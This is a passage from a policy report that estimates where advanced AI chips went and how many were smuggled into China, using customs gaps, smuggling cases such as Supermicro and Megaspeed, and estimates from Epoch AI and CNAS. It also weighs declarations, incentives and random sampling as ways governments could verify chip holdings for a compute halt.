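Despite these flaws, customs data can show roughly where chips have gone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a database released in October 2026 that combines customs records with figures on domestic production. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

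Chips can be traced through customs because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them have to cross a border to reach their users. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives this explanation and puts the American share of global AI computing power at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share at 18 per cent when Epoch AI counts chips instead of computing power. Since China has only 10 per cent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere, and inspectors there would have to count about twice as many chips to account for the same amount of computing power.

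The American share is the most useful result for a halt, because the US government has legal authority over nearly three-quarters of the hardware and could demand domestic sales records without anyone's permission. But the estimate covers where chips arrived, and some have since moved. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say they believe the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If exporters misdescribed those chips or never declared them, they would still be counted as American in the customs data.

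The estimate is also far too coarse to find a hidden cluster. One percentage point of the stock at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than sixty times the number that could break a 10²⁶ limit within a year. Officials can use national shares to help decide where to send investigators and to detect a declaration that is wrong by millions of chips, but not one that leaves out ten thousand.

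### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

When goods go from one country to another, both customs offices should record them. Comparing their figures is an old way to look for smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* applies this method to servers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $300,000 to $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 8,000 to 11,000 servers, or 64,000 to 85,000 chips.

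Smuggling would explain why the Chinese figure is higher. A smuggler has good reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia, whose government was under American pressure to control the trade, but less reason to mislead officers in China, who do not enforce American export law.

The most important innocent explanation is that the two countries may also be recording different things. Nanos and colleagues discuss this problem for Taiwan, where the mismatch is much larger. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. They explain that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A server could legally be made in Malaysia, sold to a company in Singapore and then shipped to China. If China treats Malaysian goods the same way, it would record that server as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would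 have recorded an export to Singapore.

The rule can also hide smuggling. China would record a server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as Taiwanese, so it would not appear in the Malaysian comparison. The $3.2 billion is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for what smugglers moved through Malaysia.

Other differences probably matter less. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few per cent, too little to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Some shipments leave in one year and arrive in the next. Exporters and importers sometimes choose different codes for the same machine, and customs offices may leave goods that only pass through a free-trade zone out of their export figures. The server code also includes ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China.

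Prices can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculate an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments, far more than an ordinary server costs. This is persuasive evidence that many of the machines contained AI chips. But Nanos and colleagues date the sharp rise in prices to 2026, after the two years that Juniewicz compared, so the prices are weaker evidence about the earlier gap.

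The statistics omit company names, so to trace the servers, investigators would need the individual entries behind both totals, which identify the senders and recipients. Malaysia might be willing to provide its entries. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, had set up a task force to tighten the rules. China's import entries would be more useful because they name the companies that took delivery in China. If China had joined the halt, other members could ask for those entries before sending inspectors.

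### Resale and storage

A company that replaces its AI servers can sell the old ones to a broker, who may resell them whole or break them up for parts. In most places this is legal and nobody has to report it. High prices give owners a reason to sell working servers rather than scrap them. An eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

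New rules can also prompt owners to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues report that after the November rule, some data centre operators in Southeast Asia who had signed Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Each sale would make a 2025 customer list a little less accurate. Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, reportedly told customers in the region that they could not ship servers already on order. Investigators who relied on order books would look for those servers at data centres that never received them.

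The Hong Kong stockpile is a far larger example. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. The United States had allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese companies, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports because it wants to limit its dependence on American technology. It had let some chips through, however. One source said that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months, and three sources said that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries.

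An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, that many chips working together could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days.

Export records would give a misleading picture of where these chips are. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an American official would conclude from the licence and shipping papers that the chips had reached their destination. Mainland customs would have no import record, and the companies that ordered the chips could truthfully declare that they did not have them. Officials who compared the 879,000 approved chips with the few tens of thousands known to have entered the mainland might suspect large-scale diversion, when most of the difference could be sitting in warehouses.

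To find the stockpile, investigators would need Hong Kong's import records and the files of freight companies, warehouse operators and insurers. A search for unusual electricity use would miss it, because chips in boxes draw no power. The MIRI draft's monitoring rule would apply to such a warehouse even though the chips are not connected. Officials would have to act quickly, because the stockpile is meant to be moved as soon as Beijing agrees.

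### Proposals to record later transfers

A government could avoid much of this investigation if sellers had to report each change of owner. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such a requirement in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025). The paper argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice whenever somebody exports a controlled AI chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. BIS would then have the names of successive holders of each controlled chip outside the United States, instead of only the first buyer. The proposal covers only exported chips, so it would not help trace the 72 per cent of computing power that went to the United States.

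Officials have also considered requiring licences worldwide, which would create records of first sales everywhere. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up such a system, but the government never enforced it. In March 2026 Commerce Department officials drafted regulations that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the department might change the draft substantially or drop it.

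The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule is narrower than that draft and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, but it covers some later sales. Companies now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. In the example above, the Malaysian reseller's sale to the cloud company would now require a licence, whereas in 2024 an invoice might have been the only record of it.

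A second part of the rule requires a licence, anywhere in the world, to supply chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or about 760 H100s. The control also applies when a chip's holder starts serving such customers later, even if that holder had no part in the original export. But it depends on the supplier knowing about the use, and a reseller who asks few questions may not know.

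The rule also covers data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. If they comply, BIS will have a list of large sites whose chips left the factory before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable, so some operators may challenge the requirement instead of applying.

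The rule's main changes do not include the general notification duty that CNAS proposed, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, focuses on verifying where exported chips are. Even a general duty would be slow to cover the chips already sold, because a seller would file a notice only when a chip next changed owner. An H100 that stayed in the same rack until it wore out would never appear in the records, so governments would have to ask its holder directly to learn about it.

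## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Sales and customs records show where a seller said a chip would go. If the seller lied, the records will lead an investigator to a company that no longer has the chip or never had it. Smugglers have taken large numbers of AI chips into China since October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences for such exports and generally refusing them. Nobody has counted these chips, so researchers estimate the total from known smuggling cases and from the dealers who sell the chips in China.

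Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most thorough attempt. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at that date and about a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China and excludes those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which was generally legal at the time.

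Smuggling changes who has these chips but does not add to the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded their sale. Epoch AI added the estimate to its ownership database on 30 April 2026. Inspectors would be looking for about 466,000 physical chips. This is fewer than the 660,000 H100 equivalents because roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are faster than H100s.

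### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China. For the first estimate, it listed cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The dozen cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involved a student with six chips. The two largest, the Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000), make up nearly nine-tenths of the total.

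Prosecutors have not yet proved most of these allegations in court, and some rest on newspaper reports alone, so Epoch AI discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges cuts the total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then subtracts around 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 153,000.

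The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed, by dividing by the share that journalists and authorities have detected.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This calculation is simplified. In the full version, Epoch AI draws every input at random, as in its sales model, and gets a median of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces almost the same range, so the other inputs matter much less.

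Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent and a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, without explaining the difference. The choice between these ranges mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate (see the last two rows of the table).

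A bigger weakness is that two cases account for so much of the total. Dividing by a detection rate works best with many cases of similar size. If investigators had missed the Supermicro scheme, the same method with the same 25 per cent detection rate would have given an estimate less than half as large.

More cases have appeared since April. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China. The case is not on Epoch AI's list, and the servers are hard to convert into H100-equivalents because some contained gaming cards. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, investigators in such cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Some of the smuggling of 2025 will therefore probably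 be discovered only in 2027 or later, so governments that ordered a halt now would start with an incomplete list.

### The Supermicro case

The largest entry on the list comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed in March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that three men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and diverted large quantities of them to China. The indictment does not identify the manufacturer, but all three men had links to Supermicro.

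The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors give a figure for deliveries to China for only one period. They say at least $510 million worth of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At the ratio of dollars to chips that Epoch AI uses for the whole case, that would be about 16,000 chips. Prosecutors also say that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

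One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, had not appeared in court by October.

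Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Taiwan separately indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal server exports. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

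Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but news reports of the plea do not give the number of chips that reached China. Liaw's trial may produce a better estimate.

The case also shows how easily a check can miss smuggling on this scale. In 2024 a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was already under way. Prosecutors say the defendants later showed non-working replicas to the manufacturer's auditors and reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

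### Counting the sellers in China

Dealers in China trade these chips fairly openly because receiving and selling them there is legal. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* examined dozens of sales contracts in 2025 and found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip banned for sale to China, was the most widely available. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses this openness by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells.

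Most of the inputs come from CNAS's June 2025 paper. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online, and its reporters verified 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number of distributors could be half or double the number advertising, and used a range of 38 to 150. The count could be too high because some dealers may have nothing to sell or run several online shops, or too low because the biggest may not advertise at all. CNAS also assumed that the average dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, because press reports described sales ranging from small lots to single orders of several thousand.

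Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives about 7,800 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Values near the middle, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, give 120,000.

Epoch AI kept the same range for the number of dealers in 2024 but widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July 2025. During those months the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and the Financial Times reported that one dealer handled almost $400 million in restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent, and scaled up the total to include chips that buyers import themselves.

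The width of the estimate's range also depends on whether dealers' sales rise and fall together. Treating each dealer's sales as independent would make the range too narrow, because the highs and lows would largely cancel out, while using a single random draw for every dealer would make it very wide. Epoch AI combines a market factor shared by all dealers with individual variation, which gives a range between these extremes. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

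CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave quantities, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings were similar, dealers were offering just under 100,000 chips in December 2024. CNAS warns that some listings are probably fake, and treats the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

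Epoch AI combines its two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the other estimate's 700,000 than to the diversion estimate's 530,000, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and a very high draw from one pulls up an ordinary draw from the other. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. They are not completely independent, since some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

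### How far the other estimates agree

Two other groups have published estimates. CNAS covered 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the count to 2025 in its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The table uses the figures from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
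|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Taken from CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates have changed a great deal as news came in. In October 2023, CNAS gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Its later median was eleven times as high. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it, so one case raised the estimate by 30 per cent.

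The CNAS model may also give too little weight to large front companies. It assigns a 75 per cent probability to small-scale dealers being the only major channel in 2024, and 20 per cent to large fronts operating alongside them. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations each involve tens of thousands of chips passing through one large buyer.

The three estimates are close partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted each chip as an H100, although Epoch AI thinks about a third of the chips in that figure were weaker A100s. Epoch AI also took its dealer numbers and sales volumes from CNAS, and both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI used the Supermicro case and the Financial Times investigation. Epoch AI also received feedback from the researchers who produced the two earlier estimates.

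ChinaTalk estimates that the computing power available to China, including chips rented abroad, totals 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague independently estimated the total from the needs of Chinese AI models and got nearly the same number. This agreement is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because the total would still be about 2.35 million without any smuggled chips, well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

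The estimates cover only China and stop at the end of 2025, so none of them includes all the smuggled chips that a halt would have to deal with. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that almost 9,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If one operator had all of those chips and they were as fast as H100s, they alone could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in a few months.

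### Chips with a known buyer

These estimates suggest how many chips are missing, but they locate almost none of them. To identify buyers, researchers have to search documents for individual purchases, which turns up far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026) reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, those shipments would contain a few hundred chips. Together, the two counts are about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000.

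These counts are incomplete, but unlike the larger estimates, they give inspectors specific places to look. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) names, for example, a state-owned telecommunications institute that awarded a contract for four A100s, and a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. On their own, four A100s would fall far below the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold, so a halt on those terms would not require the institute to register them.

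Government purchasing records can also reveal networks of suppliers. Costello (2026), writing for the business-data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 organisations and companies involved in buying Nvidia chips. Many of the notices named the products. The notices are good leads, but they can show that an organisation wanted a chip without proving that it received one. Private AI companies, which might have larger clusters, have no similar duty to publish what they buy.

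Court records often show most of the route that smuggled chips took. The Wire China, a business magazine, describes a case in which a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, each designed for up to eight chips, from Lenovo in October 2024. Investigators traced the shipment from North Carolina to Hong Kong, but the court documents don't name the buyer, a company in Shenzhen.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Supermicro defendants and their associates exchanged messages about where in China to send the servers. American investigators may therefore already have unpublished delivery addresses for part of the largest known case. An inspector who found one of these servers could identify it by checking its serial number against the manufacturer's records. Investigators have no seller, serial number or address to start from for the smuggling that Epoch AI infers from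 its detection rate.

### Working back from the sellers

American officials could do little of this work inside China. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries reportedly limit investigations there by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau had six export control officers across East, South and Southeast Asia when CNAS published its paper. Private researchers also have trouble investigating there. CNAS notes that researchers who traced American chips to Russian weapons relied on equipment that Ukrainian soldiers had collected, and nobody in China has the same reason to help.

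If China joined a halt, its police would be much better placed to trace smuggled chips. They could start with the dealers that journalists have found and order them to hand over contracts, bank records and delivery addresses. A dealer who broke no Chinese law has less reason to destroy these records than a smuggler in Singapore or California. A buyer could also declare its chips without confessing to a crime, if Chinese officials promised not to pass its name to American prosecutors.

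The number of transactions might be manageable. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At an average of 250 per order, the 466,000 chips would have taken fewer than 2,000 orders. Orders vary from a handful of chips to several thousand, but the largest ones matter most for a halt and probably leave the most paperwork.

Investigators would still lose track of some chips. According to the Financial Times, distributors sold B200s to firms that supply data centres, so the first customer in a dealer's books may be another middleman. Dealers who misdescribed their imports could have reason to fear Chinese customs officers even if the sale was legal. The Chinese government might also refuse to let foreign inspectors see records of military purchases. Other countries would then have to take its word that it had followed up every sale.

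Even perfect records from every dealer would miss many of the chips. If dealers handled 82 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 119,000 went to buyers who arranged their own imports. At the top of Epoch AI's range for dealers, 96 per cent, those buyers would still have about 26,000. That is about eight times the 3,200 H100-equivalents that could break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Chinese officials would therefore also need those buyers to come forward, or have to search for the chips themselves.

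## Taking declarations and checking them on site

A government can reach owners who don't appear in dealers' records by ordering everyone who holds AI chips to declare them. Inspectors then visit some of the sites to see whether the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart recommend this sequence for an international agreement, followed by security cameras that would show whether chips later left the building. The approach needs no new technology, so they think inspections could start immediately wherever governments granted access.

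### The declaration form

A government could set a lower reporting threshold than the MIRI draft's 16 H100-equivalents and apply it to all the chips an owner has. Under the draft, a company with one eight-chip server in each of five cities has no covered cluster unless it links the machines, although it could bring all 40 chips together within days. An order that applied to anyone with at least one AI server would cover that company. Many universities and start-ups that pose no threat would also have to report, but declaring one server is little work. Police who later found an undeclared server would not have to prove that it belonged to a larger cluster.

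Many chip owners rent space in other firms' data centres, so the order would work best if the owner and the data centre's operator filed separate declarations. An owner who wanted to leave out a rack would then need the operator to leave it out too. Each declaration could be a list with one line per chip.

| Entry | What officials would use it for |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the chip and its server | Matching the maker's records; spotting a chip that two holders have declared |
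| Building, room and rack | Finding the chip during a visit |
| Owner, with parent company and subsidiaries | Adding up what one organisation controls |
| Operator of the building | Comparing the owner's list with the landlord's |
| Seller and date of purchase | Tracing other customers of the same seller |
| Condition: running, stored, broken or in transit | Finding chips that use no electricity |

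### Reasons to report and reasons to hide

The five hyperscalers would probably report nearly everything. They already keep registers of their equipment for accounting and tax, and a false declaration would require many employees to keep quiet. The MIRI draft also gives them a reason to declare their chips, because it allows people to keep using existing AI models, so declared chips could keep earning money. A company would have to hide any undeclared chips from customers, repair firms and its own auditors.

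Other holders have more to lose by declaring their chips. A cloud company may not want rivals or customers to learn how much capacity it has. An owner may suspect that the government wants the list so it can confiscate the chips later. Buyers of smuggled chips may fear prosecution. Some owners will also overlook a machine in a cupboard.

Penalties and payments can change whether a holder declares a chip or hides it. Suppose a hidden chip is worth *V* to its holder, a declared one is worth *C* (in compensation or continued lawful use), the chance of discovery is *p*, and a holder who is caught loses the chip and pays a fine *F*. Hiding the chip is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*V* − *pF* is greater than *C*. At the prices sellers in mainland China were asking in October 2026, an H200 was worth roughly $100,000. If the chance of discovery is 25 per cent and the government offers nothing for declared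 chips, the fine has to exceed $300,000 a chip to make hiding unprofitable. Offering $31,000 a chip, about the 2025 price of an H100, lowers that threshold to $176,000. If the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $590,000 even with the payment.

Nobody knows the chance of discovery, and prison would deter some people more than any fine. But the arithmetic is still a reason for a government to offer money as well as threaten punishment, especially before its inspectors have had time to find anybody. Neither money nor threats would have much effect on a chip holder secretly backed by its own government.

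An amnesty is a cheaper way to get holders to declare their chips. The government could promise not to prosecute past export offences if the holder filed a full and truthful declaration by a deadline. But smugglers would escape punishment, and future smugglers might expect the same treatment. A narrower amnesty would protect the current holder but not the seller, whom the holder would have to name. Investigators could then use each declaration to look for the seller's other buyers.

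One country's promise may not be enough, however. The Singapore police and the US Department of Justice have both been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. A company in that position would want assurances from both governments before it admitted anything to either.

### Buying chips or moving them

A government could also buy the chips. At $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the entire stock at the end of 2025 would cost about $620 billion. The 3 million H100-equivalents whose owners Epoch AI groups as "Other" would cost about $93 billion, and the 660,000 thought to have been smuggled into China would cost about $20 billion. The Chinese holders would probably want far more, given what they could get from another buyer.

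Buying a chip removes the owner's reason to hide it, and the government can then store or destroy it. The offer to buy would have to exclude chips made after a fixed date, or dealers could order new ones and sell them to the government at a profit. Serial numbers would help officials enforce the cut-off.

Housing the chips in monitored buildings costs less because the owner keeps them. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips there at first. A hyperscaler would not have to move anything if the authorities monitored its existing data centres. A smaller cloud company might have to move its racks and would want payment for the transport and the lost business, but it could then go on renting out its chips for permitted work.

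Buying the chips makes most sense for small, scattered holdings, such as a university's three old servers or a broker's stock of used A100s. Moving them into a monitored building might cost more than they are worth, and leaving them in place would give inspectors another site to check.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors could not examine every chip, so they would draw serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a given chip is in place is 1 − *f*, and the chance that inspectors find at least one missing chip in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) checks, which is about 3/*f* when *f* is small.

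| Chips absent from a declaration of 1 million | Share absent | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,200 | 0.32% | 935 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 320 | 0.032% | 9,400 |
| 32 | 0.0032% | 94,000 |

A few hundred checks can expose a declaration that is badly wrong. Sampling is also practical for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which 3,200 H100-equivalents could break within a year. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which only 32 H100-equivalents could break in the same time, inspectors would have to examine almost a tenth of the chips. The work also grows with the length of the list. In a declaration of 20 million chips, roughly the number sold by the end of 2025, finding a gap of 3,200 would take about 18,700 checks.

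These figures depend on a random sample. Inspectors would have to choose the serial numbers after the holder had submitted a final list. They would also have to give little notice of their visits, so that nobody could move chips to the next site before they arrived. At each site, they would need to confirm the identity of the chip itself, and preferably run a short test on it, to rule out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

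Checking only a few sites to save on travel can make inspectors much less likely to find missing chips. Suppose a company declares a million chips at 100 sites of 10,000, and one of the sites is empty. One per cent of the chips are missing, so inspectors who checked 300 chosen at random from the whole list would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If they visited only ten sites chosen at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of picking the empty one, even if they examined every chip at the sites they visited.

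A gap, meaning a declared chip that inspectors can't find, can have an innocent cause. If careless record-keeping makes half a per cent of a declaration's lines wrong, 3,000 checks will turn up about 15 gaps even when the declaration is honest. The inspectors would have to ask about each one, and some of the chips would be at a repair shop or in the next room. Inspectors can still use the number of gaps to estimate how many chips are absent overall. Three gaps in 3,000 checks of a million-chip declaration would suggest about 1,000 absent chips, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 200 to 2,900.

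A sample drawn from a declaration can only test whether the chips listed in it were declared correctly. A company that owns a million chips, hides 50,000 and truthfully declares the other 950,000 would pass even if inspectors examined every declared chip. Officials need a list that the company did not write if they are to learn anything about the hidden chips.

### Counting Megaspeed's chips

The attempts to count Megaspeed's chips show how much depends on having such a list. The company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online, which cites customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half were Blackwells. Megaspeed rented capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which American rules allowed. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed's imports drew attention when US officials noticed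 that they did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

Nvidia did much of the counting itself. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia said its staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number unaccounted for.

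A second Bloomberg investigation, in November 2026, found a problem with the sales figures as well. Nvidia had told US officials how many chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Bloomberg was comparing the count with the customs total, Nvidia's figure was about 86,000.

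| What was counted | Who counted, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg, from customs records | At least 136,000 chips |
| Sales through hardware partners | Nvidia, for US officials | 50,000 too low; probably about 86,000 |
| Blackwells in data centres | Nvidia's staff, on visits | A few thousand |
| Chips in warehouses | Nvidia's staff, on visits | No public figure |
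| Goods at Megaspeed, June 2025 | US agents with Singapore police | No public figure |

If Megaspeed had declared all 136,000 chips and 50,000 were absent, ten random checks would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had declared only the 86,000 that were in place, checking every declared chip would not have revealed the other 50,000. Journalists found the discrepancy through customs records that neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed had written.

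Several innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. Some chips may have been waiting for installation. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a press report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Other chips may have arrived after Nvidia made its count. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. They would explain about a third of the 50,000 if Nvidia counted before they arrived and Bloomberg's total included them. Customs entries can also include replacement parts, or the same machine twice if it leaves and returns.

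The other possibility is that the chips were diverted to China. In November 2026, news reports said a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Taiwanese company that built the rack is looking into the reports, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). A rack of this type holds only 72 chips, so it is little evidence of where the other tens of thousands are, but its serial number could show whether Megaspeed had bought it.

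Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, including American export controls, and in November 2026 it described its business as "legitimate and lawful". Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be", and a month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they held no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. If the operators had filed their own declarations, officials would have seen the contradiction at once.

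The official investigation has taken at least two years. It began in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

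Eighteen months after the visit, neither government had published a reconciled count. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. The police were still investigating the company and six other people.

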